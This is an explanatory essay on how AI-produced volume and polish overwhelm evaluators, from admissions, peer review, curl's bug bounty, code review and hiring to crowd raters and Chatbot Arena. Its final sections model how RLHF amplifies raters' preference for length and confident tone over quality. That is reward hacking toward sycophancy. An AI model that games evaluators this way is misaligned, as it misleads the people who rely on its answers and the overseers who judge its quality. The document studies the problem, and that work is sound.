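Before AI, admissions essays contained some information about how students would perform in college. In *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success* (2014), Pennebaker and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 essays by students entering college. Students who used more articles and prepositions, a sign of formal and analytical writing, tended to earn higher grades over the next four years.

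But the essays also reflected applicants' circumstances. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores* (2021), Alvero and colleagues studied 60,000 applications to the University of California and found that the essays were more closely related to family income than SAT scores were. Some applicants already had an advantage because they could pay a consultant or ask a well-educated parent for help, and AI made such help much cheaper.

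Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical rating in its 2023–24 admissions round. Its dean of admissions, Christoph Guttentag, said Duke no longer assumed an essay showed the applicant's own writing ability, partly because of AI and partly because of consultants. Staff still read the essays to learn about the applicant, although AI can also help applicants choose or invent the facts they include.

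### Why detectors do not restore the signal

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Early ones were unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own, which had caught only 26% of AI-written text. Topaz and Bahl describe a 2023 test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which about a fifth of AI-written passages passed as human. About half passed after a person edited them or a program paraphrased them.

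Some detectors also wrongly flagged human writing far too often. In another 2023 test that Topaz and Bahl cite, Liang and colleagues ran 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth graders.

Newer detectors are better. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2026) tested four on 160 documents and found that they rarely flagged human writing as AI-generated. One detector did well even on disguised AI text. But only 40 of the documents were written entirely by humans, too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 5%. The researchers advised against using detectors as the only evidence in important decisions.

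Even a low error rate can harm many students, because most of the essays a detector checks may be honest. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 essays. The first two rows use the accuracy the software company Turnitin initially claimed for its detector, which was that it caught 97% of AI writing and wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest work. Turnitin later said that results in real use differed from its laboratory results. The other rows are hypothetical cases in which students edit the AI's text.

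| AI-written essays | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest essays as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 (97%) | 90 (1%) | 8% |
| 200 | 194 (97%) | 98 (1%) | 34% |
| 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 90 (1%) | 15% |
| 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 450 (5%) | 47% |

False accusations are therefore a larger share of all accusations when fewer students cheat. An honest student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows over a degree. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a student who submits 30 honest essays has a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

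Human review can remove some mistakes. At Purdue, three staff members each spent about eight hours checking suspicious homework and found too little evidence to pursue four of the 150 students with the highest scores. But the staff could see how each program had developed over time, which a teacher with only a finished essay cannot do.

Even a perfect AI detector would show only whether a model wrote the sentences, while the teacher wants to know whether the student understood the argument. It would flag a student who understood the topic and used AI to improve the prose, and it might pass one who got every idea from a model and then wrote the essay themselves.

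### What a grade for writing with AI would certify

As in hiring, some of this problem disappears if skill with AI is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Hausman and Weisburd see signs that students are gaining AI-specific skills, though possibly at the expense of traditional ones. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* argues that universities can reasonably grade AI-assisted work if they include skill with AI in their learning outcomes and marking criteria. The problem remains when students use AI but the grade is still supposed to certify independent knowledge.

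A grade for AI-assisted writing would show that a student can produce work of a certain quality with particular tools, but not that the student could notice a model's mistake in an unfamiliar case or explain the subject without help. Grades would also be hard to compare across years, or between students in the same year unless the university gave them all the same model.

The grade would also have to measure something the student added. At Reading, a one-sentence instruction was enough for a good mark in most modules, so a good mark there required almost no skill with AI. Teachers could reserve good marks for work clearly better than a current model's, but each new model makes that standard harder to meet, as Anthropic found with its take-home test. Universities that also want to certify unaided knowledge will need separate evidence of it, such as supervised writing or an oral exam.

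## When producing work is cheap and checking it is not

AI can overwhelm evaluators without impairing their judgment. A careful reading may reveal as much as it ever did, but the number of submissions can grow much faster than the time reviewers have to read them.

Suppose a journal editor has time to read 50 manuscripts and can always recognize a good one after reading it. If 100 arrive, 20 of them good, and the editor reads 50 at random, they find 10 good ones on average. Then AI helps authors write more, and 300 arrive, 25 of them good. The editor again reads 50 at random and now finds about 4 good ones, less than half as many as before, even though more good manuscripts arrived.

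How much this matters depends on what the evaluator needs. An employer with one job to fill would still have about a 99% chance of finding at least one good applicant among the 50, but the chance of reading the best applicant's letter would fall from 50% to 17%. A security team that must find every real flaw in a pile of reports would miss about 21 of the 25.

### How polish removes the quick reject

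Reviewers usually skim first and throw out whatever is obviously bad. Suppose a full reading takes 30 minutes, so the editor's 50 readings take 25 hours. Suppose also that a two-minute skim eliminates the three quarters of bad manuscripts that are garbled or clumsy, and no good ones. The editor skims each manuscript, reads it in full if it passes, and stops after 25 hours.

| Manuscripts | Good ones among them | Found with a quick reject | Found without one |
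|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 300 | 25 | 11 | 4 |

Tripling the pile cuts the number of good manuscripts the editor finds from 20 to 11. If the pile stays the same but every manuscript is polished, skimming no longer helps and the number falls to 10. Polish therefore does about as much damage as volume in this example, and together they reduce the number to 4. The loss would be smaller in practice, because editors who skim also reject good work that is badly written.

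Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that length and good prose no longer separate good papers from bad ones, and that one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos therefore wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. That would keep polish from misleading them, but it would not restore the time they used to save by quickly rejecting badly written papers.

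### More manuscripts, and a signal that reversed

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a large study of AI's effect on scientific writing. It covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024.

The researchers had to infer who used AI. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often different words appeared in the two versions. If a later abstract was worded enough like the rewritten ones, they counted the paper as AI-assisted and its authors as AI users from then on.

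Authors who started using AI then posted more papers than similar authors who did not. The increase was 36% in a repository that covers mostly mathematics, physics and computer science, 53% in one for biology, and 60% in one for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The increase was largest for people who probably found English hardest. Among biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 89%, compared with 40% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

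Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers with more complex writing, meaning longer sentences and words, were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal.

The researchers conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but AI also makes writing more complex, so the most complex AI-assisted papers may be those whose authors edited least. Such authors may be careless in other ways too. Some reviewers may also have recognized the AI style and marked the paper down for it. An editor couldn't reverse the old rule anyway, because nobody tells the editor which papers involved AI.

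The method for inferring AI use from text uses only abstracts, doesn't identify which co-author used AI, and misses people who edit the model's text heavily. Random mistakes of this kind would make the two groups look more alike, so they probably don't explain why the groups show opposite patterns. The figures for output are less reliable. An author who writes more papers has more chances to trigger the detector, and people may take up AI just when they have a lot to write. Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the increase. Their data also end before models that reason at length became available.

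Even a moderate rise in output creates a lot of extra work for reviewers. ICLR's reviewers wrote about 28,000 reports on those 7,243 submissions, or nearly four per submission. If every researcher wrote 50% more papers, each would also have to review 50% more.

AI can do some of the reading. Organizers of the AAAI-26 conference added AI reviews to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54% of the authors and committee members who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful. But 49% said the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Reviews like these may improve decisions without saving reviewers much time.

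### The curl project's bug reports

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws in curl. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project had paid a little over $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

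For years, more than 15% of the reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, while the number of reports more than doubled, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). If reports rose from 100 to 200, real ones would have fallen from about 15 to fewer than 10, and the team would have had to check twice as many reports to find them.

The false reports were often well written. The free software news site LWN describes one from May 2025 that claimed to have found a new attack on curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It included a demonstration of the attack, instructions for reproducing it and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had "wasted far too much time" on it. Before AI, someone who knew nothing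 about curl could hardly have written such a report, so its detail was a good reason to take it seriously.

The project stopped paying on January 31, 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money encouraged people to send junk, since a false report took almost no effort. But other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase over the previous year, so payment can't be the whole explanation. Stenberg did not claim to know the rest. Stenberg also rejected charging a fee for each report, partly because it would keep out some people with real findings.

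By April 2026 the junk had almost disappeared. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities was back at 15% or 16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI use. Ending the payments may have helped, but the project had also switched reporting platforms twice and AI tools had improved, so it's hard to say what caused the change.

The workload kept growing anyway. In *The pressure*, published in May 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. If 15% of reports are real, one report a day means about one real vulnerability a week. Someone has to confirm each one, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost the entire working day on reports and thought about cutting back for health reasons.

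Curl's users benefit because each confirmed report leads to a repair. But the case shows that more informative submissions do not necessarily mean less work for the people who read them. After false reports had wasted its time, the team received true ones that created work it couldn't responsibly refuse, because attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools.

Proposed changes to curl's code caused much less trouble than vulnerability reports. About 200 automated checks run on each change, and nobody on the team needs to look at it until it passes. A vulnerability report is much harder to check automatically because it is a claim about what an attacker could do.

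### Code that colleagues approve without comment

Companies face a similar problem with their own employees' work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

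The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human effort still increased, because there were 310 pull requests at the end of this period for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number with a human reviewer's comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

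The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. An overloaded evaluator can leave some work unread, as the editor in the example did, or go through everything and look at each item less closely. The second is harder for others to notice, because the records still show an approval.

Quality did not drop suddenly, though. He and colleagues found that the company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and follow-up bug fixes gave no sign of trouble either. AI review may have caught most of the mistakes, or the old human reviews may never have caught many. The measures would also miss some damage, such as code that works today but is hard to change later. The study covered a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, many new code repositories and a strong push to use AI, so others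 may see smaller gains in output.

### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) estimates that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half of their work week to read everything their AI agents write.

Departments differ widely around the average. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, an employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read a week's output, one in legal and policy work 26 hours, and one in finance 43 hours. An engineer or researcher would need 424 hours, more than twice the hours in a week, to read over six million words.

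Nobody needs to read all of this. Agents write out many intermediate steps, and an engineer can often run a program instead of reading about it. But 250 words a minute is a reading pace, and checking a contract or a calculation takes longer. The estimate is best read as evidence that employees have to choose what to look at. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so most firms are probably well short of this point.

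Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the elapsed time in the company's agent sessions went to waiting for human input. The share of their sessions that employees spent managing agents instead of doing the work itself rose from 10% to 22%.

Someone who doesn't check an agent's work can leave the checking to colleagues. Suppose an employee spends five minutes having a model write a long report and sends it to six people, who each spend 20 minutes on it before realizing it contains nothing useful. The firm has lost two hours of their time to save perhaps one hour of the sender's. People find it harder to ignore a colleague's report than a stranger's job application, so they are likely to read further before giving up.

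Managers may reward this behavior if they count what people produce. In the study of the software company, the official measure recorded the rise in output but not the decline in human review. Some developers described the AI output they reviewed as "an endless stream of AI slop".

### How many more applications?

Job applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute, according to LinkedIn figures reported in The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story. A consultant in Utah who advertised a remote technology job on the site received 400 applications in 12 hours and more than 1,200 within days. Three months later, the consultant was still narrowing them down.

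LinkedIn's numbers come from the company, which sells recruiting services, and they have varied. In October 2025 a LinkedIn representative gave the same percentage but a rate of nearly 9,500 applications a minute (Caldwell, 2025, *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say*). A year later, LinkedIn's chief executive said job seekers were each sending about 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). If each person sends only 30% more than several years ago, AI-assisted mass applying probably can't account for a 45% rise in a single year. More people must have been applying too, perhaps because jobs were harder to find.

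Other figures come from companies that sell hiring software. Fortune (2025) reported that a Greenhouse survey found nearly half of job seekers were submitting more applications than the year before. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post by a firm that sells résumé help, reports Workday's finding that the median filled job attracted 69 applicants in 2026, up from 58 a year earlier. These companies all benefit if employers feel overwhelmed. Still, their figures are consistent with Freelancer.com's records, in which the average number of applications per job post more than doubled after ChatGPT's release.

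Workday also found that the time to fill a job had hardly changed, at around 60 days. If recruiters spent the same total time reading as before, each application got about 16% less time. The shortage of time is far worse for popular jobs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, quotes the head of a startup that received 23,000 applications in 30 days for eight jobs. One person spending two minutes on each application would need about 19 working weeks to read them all.

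Applicants have good reason to send more applications, because anyone who holds back while others send more is less likely to be hired. But if every applicant sends twice as many for the same number of jobs, each application is half as likely to succeed. The average applicant is no better off, and employers have twice as much to read. Greenhouse's Chait calls this an "AI doom loop".

### Whom the shortcuts harm

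When evaluators can't read everything, it makes sense to start with people who have done good work before. Suppose 60 of the editor's 300 manuscripts come from well-known authors, and 10 of those are good. The other 240 come from unknown authors and include 15 good ones. An editor who spends all 50 readings on well-known authors will find about 8 good manuscripts, twice as many as by choosing at random. But the editor will read none of the manuscripts by unknown authors, which include 15 of the 25 good ones.

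Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may come to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions as writing quality becomes a weaker sign of a paper's merit. That would hurt researchers at little-known universities, including many of those who have gained most from AI's help with English. They can now write as well as anyone else, but good writing may no longer persuade editors to consider their work.

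Employers on Freelancer.com have already begun giving more weight to reputation scores when choosing whom to contact. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favor established workers over newcomers. The disadvantage can also reinforce itself, because newcomers who aren't hired can't build a reputation.

Reading applications in the order they arrive is less neutral than it seems, because it favors people who apply within minutes, and software can do that better than a person who reads the job post first. It also favors people who can watch for new posts all day.

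Choosing manuscripts at random gives every submission the same chance, including those from unknown authors, but it favors people who submit more than once. If the editor reads one manuscript in six, an author who submits one has a 17% chance of being read, while an author who submits ten has an 84% chance of having at least one read. This encourages people to submit more. Choosing authors at random instead would remove that incentive, provided that the same person can't enter under several names.

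## Why people judge polished AI answers to be better

Raters who compare AI answers are often as short of time as editors and recruiters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid online workers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and asked them to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. Workers typically earned just over £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

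Polish could sway a rater in two ways. A rater who can't check an answer may treat polish as a clue to its quality, as employers did with tailored proposals. This was reasonable while people who wrote well about a subject usually knew it well, but raters may keep doing it after that stops being true. Polish may also change how the rater perceives the content, so that a false statement looks true or goes unnoticed.

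People can stop using polish as a clue to quality, as employers on Freelancer.com did once AI could write application letters. But if polish changes how a rater sees the content itself, the rater will sincerely report that a polished answer is accurate. A separate accuracy score won't remove that effect, because polish will have influenced that score too.

### The halo effect and ease of processing

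In 1920 Edward Thorndike examined the ratings that army officers gave their subordinates. The officers scored physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but the scores were more closely related than the traits could plausibly be. Officers who thought well of a soldier in general tended to give him high marks for everything. Psychologists call this tendency for one impression to influence others the halo effect.

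People may not notice that polish affects their judgment. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who spoke with a European accent. The teacher acted warmly in one film and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking the teacher had affected these ratings. A rater who likes an answer's tone and headings might likewise rate it as more accurate and believe they had judged only the facts.

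People also tend to think better of what they can take in easily. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were slightly more likely to believe simple statements about geography when the color of the text made them easier to read.

Impressive language can also backfire. In experiments published in 2006, Daniel Oppenheimer replaced words in graduate admission essays with longer synonyms, and readers became less willing to admit the writers. Readers also judged authors less intelligent when the font was hard to read. But when the text was hard to read because the printout was obviously faint, they overcorrected and judged the author more favorably. So people can discount an irrelevant feature if they notice it, but may not do so by the right amount.

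Headings and short sentences make an answer easier to read, but long words make it harder. Different kinds of polish may therefore have opposite effects, as they did in the Dutch students' cover letters.

### Raters find fewer errors in confident answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how many errors raters find. They asked five language models to summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Hidden instructions told the models to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline version had no hidden instruction.

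The experiment produced 1,500 answers. One group of workers marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors found by workers | Factual errors found by researchers | Misstatements of the request found by workers | Misstatements of the request found by researchers |
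|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Workers reported factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in authoritative ones. The researchers found more errors in the authoritative answers, so tone was a poor guide to accuracy. They checked only about 60 answers of each type, though, so the difference in errors could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

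The researchers knew what they were testing, which may have influenced their checks. But the workers' own figures also show the pattern. They reported three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in authoritative ones.

This result fits both explanations. Workers may have seen the errors less clearly, or they may have assumed a confident answer was probably right and skipped the check. Another test in the same paper is clearer evidence of a halo effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less likely to be true, and workers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory.

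Workers gave higher overall ratings to answers they found more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) and more complex (0.53). Complexity did not noticeably affect how many factual errors they reported. The researchers found fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones, so it may have been reasonable for workers to treat complexity as a clue to quality. Factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

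All five models in the experiment date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The finding about raters may hold up better, but the effect may not be the same size for current models, whose errors are rarer and probably harder to spot.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice because a reader has to know the fact or look it up, whereas fluency is enough to spot a grammatical mistake.

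### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much people trust AI answers. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some judged answers to multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, though most of them lacked the expertise to do so. Others judged answers to trivia questions.

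In the first experiment, participants saw the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. For the multiple-choice questions, the model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation could not improve the answer.

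The same experiment shows that style can be informative when it is tied to accuracy. A language model assigns a probability to its chosen answer, which partly indicates whether the answer is right. When explanations used hesitant language for low probabilities and confident language for high ones, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some length also helps people judge an answer. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how well people judged AI answers of different lengths. People were more accurate overall with medium-length answers than with short ones, but long answers brought no comparable benefit. Very short answers may contain too little reasoning to check, and long ones may contain more than people can check carefully.

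### Newer models and expert raters

More recent studies find that people still prefer AI writing, though most of these studies can't fully separate style from content. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts made over 1,200 evaluations of advice that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Reddit users gave in response to 50 real posts asking for help. The experts rated the AI advice higher on every dimension, even compared with the most popular human replies.

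The experts also flagged the AI advice as AI-written far more often than the human advice, so recognizing AI writing did not stop them from preferring it. Their preference is weak evidence of bias, because the AI advice may have been better. But the ratings didn't match how advanced the models were, since GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every dimension.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) comes closer to isolating style, because its raters compared scientific texts by people with AI-polished versions of the same texts. The raters tended to find the polished versions clearer and more exciting, but they were divided on trustworthiness, with some clearly favoring the human originals and others the AI versions. If polish worked only through a general halo effect, we would expect it to raise all the ratings, so the raters seem to have judged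 some qualities separately.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), raters judged explanations of why a system had recommended something. They gave the best ratings to a version whose claims about the user's preferences and the system's workings could not be correct. Longer explanations also tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.46. The raters may have had no way of knowing that the claims were false, in which case a detailed explanation would have seemed more useful than a vague one.

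### Adjusting public rankings for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, explains how to estimate how much of a model's success is associated with the length and formatting of its answers.

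The standard ranking gives each model a strength β and predicts votes with the formula that reward models use, with strengths in place of scores. LMSYS added terms for style:

chance that A wins = 1/(1 + e^−d), where d = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

- The four z's compare the answers' length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, z starts as (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B), which LMSYS then rescales so that one unit is one standard deviation.
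- Each γ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning.

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, because twenty extra words matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

The computer finds the β's and γ's that best fit all the votes at once. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the length term accounts for those wins, and the model's estimated strength falls. LMSYS estimated the γ for length at 0.249, so if two models are equally strong and one gives an answer longer by one standard deviation, that model should win 56% of the time. If the model with the longer answer had a strength 0.1 lower than the other's, it should still win about 54% of the time.

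The coefficients (γ) for formatting were all about 0.03 or less. But when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so votes alone aren't enough to determine exactly how much each feature contributes.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later adjusted for emojis and emotional tone as well. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for these features lowered expressive models such as Grok 3 in the rankings and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

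In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied the same method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, or a 54% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model. When they also accounted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase in odds fell to 11%, or a 53% chance of winning. Answers with more varied vocabulary also won more often.

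When many models are close in strength, small advantages in single votes can move a model many places in a ranking. The table gives some of the larger changes. LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, while the French figures are adjusted only for formatting.

| Site | Model | Original rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
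| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Large | 3 | 24 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Small | 9 | 33 |

Most models on the French site moved much less, and the original and adjusted ratings correlated at 0.985. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. A model's rank can therefore depend heavily on which features the analyst counts as style.

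### Is good formatting part of quality?

A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps than in a dense paragraph, and a long answer may cover an exception that a short one leaves out. If better models write more complete and better organized answers, adjusting their ratings for length and formatting underrates them. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may be correlated, and Zilinskas and colleagues found that the models people preferred also tended to use more formatting.

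Some evidence suggests that voters reward formatting when it suits the task. On the French site, answers with code blocks, which set program code apart from other text, were more likely to win when the request involved code but less likely to win when it involved writing. Answers with bold text were more likely to win for most kinds of request, but bold showed no clear benefit in translations, where it has little use. These comparisons are exploratory because the researchers sorted requests by keywords.

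If formatting were mainly a source of bias, adjusting the rankings for it should bring them closer to models' scores on tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests, and the adjustment slightly weakened the agreement with every one. For the broadest measure, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. None of the differences was large enough to rule out chance, and people may reasonably want things from an answer that ability tests don't measure. Still, there is no good reason to treat the adjusted ranking as the true one, and the researchers recommend publishing both.

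The French votes also give some support to the idea that people rely on polish when they have little else to go on. After a single exchange, one standard deviation more bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning, compared with only 3% after a longer conversation. Voters who have seen how a model responds to follow-up questions have better evidence of its quality. However, varied vocabulary mattered almost as much in long conversations as in short ones, and people who choose to continue a conversation may differ in other ways from those who don't.

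Only an experiment could settle how much formatting alone sways people. A site could show some visitors a formatted answer and others the same words as plain text, and compare the votes. LMSYS and Zilinskas et al. both call for randomized tests.

### How stable are raters' judgments?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no real preference about the content of an answer, and that some make up a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out. One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user said hello and a model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Adjusting for style assumes that raters do have a real preference about content.

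The researchers also looked at how 100 people had rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI model. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, about 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and about 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

For 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency wasn't just random error around the same average.

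Consistent raters aren't necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 will look very consistent because scores have little room to vary near the top of the scale, and this could explain part of the link. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would lead to better models. They also studied harm rather than polish, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But raters with no firm view still need some basis for a score, and they can see tone and formatting most easily.

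More raters help only if their errors are independent. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of 25 raters will pick it about 85% of the time. If polish misleads them all, so that each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 15% of the time, and adding raters will lower that further.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analyzed a well-known set of training data that Anthropic released in 2022. It contains about 169,000 pairs of answers, each marked with the answer the rater chose. The chosen answers were only about three words longer on average, which seems to suggest that raters hardly care about length.

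However, this average depends on how much the two answers differed in length as well as on how strongly raters preferred longer ones. If the answers in every pair differed by 20 words and raters chose the longer one 57% of the time, the chosen answers would be only 2.8 words longer on average. Yet that preference would be about as strong as the one LMSYS estimated for a length difference of one standard deviation. Most pairs in Anthropic's data did differ little in length.

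The average could also hide opposite preferences, because the data include both ordinary and harmful requests. Raters may have liked fuller answers to the ordinary requests but short refusals of the harmful ones. Length did help predict their choices. When Oprea and Bâra added it as a separate input to a reward model, the model scored the chosen answer higher in 75% of pairs, up from 72%.

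## What training on human ratings does to an AI model

In RLHF, the reward model predicts a rater's choice from the difference between two answers' rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d). If raters choose longer answers a little more often than the content justifies, length will earn a little extra reward, and training can turn that slight preference into a strong habit.

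### How a small bias grows

Suppose a model can answer a question in a long version or a short one, both equally good, and writes each half the time. If raters choose the long version 56% of the time, about the preference LMSYS estimated for a length difference of one standard deviation, the equation gives it a reward 0.24 higher than the short version's.

In theory, the best compromise between raising the reward and keeping the model close to its starting point is

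new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to explain how training enlarges raters' biases. In the example, a β of 1 leads the model to write the long version 56% of the time, exactly as often as raters chose it. With a β of 10, it writes the long version 92% of the time, although the raters disagreed almost evenly.

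A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N: generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If the two versions differ only in length, the highest-scoring of four answers will be a long one 94% of the time, however small the bias. In practice answers also differ in quality, and a large enough difference can outweigh a small bias. Shapira and colleagues point out that neither method can amplify something the original model never does.

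Length is rarely the only bias, and training may find several of them easier to exploit than quality. An example with made-up numbers shows what follows. Suppose that

reward = quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence

and that training can change each trait only at a cost. The cost is 4 times the square of the change for quality and 1 times the square for length and for confidence, and the total budget is 1. Quality costs more because it is usually harder to make an answer better than to make it longer or more confident.

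The reward is highest when the last bit of budget adds the same reward wherever training uses it. Length and confidence then each change by twice as much as quality does. If quality rises by q, the three changes together use 4q² + (2q)² + (2q)² = 12q² of the budget, so q is 0.29. The table shows this result and the results when the reward leaves out one or both biases.

| What the reward includes | Change in quality | Change in length | Change in confidence |
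|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, length and confidence | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Quality and confidence | 0.35 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Quality only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

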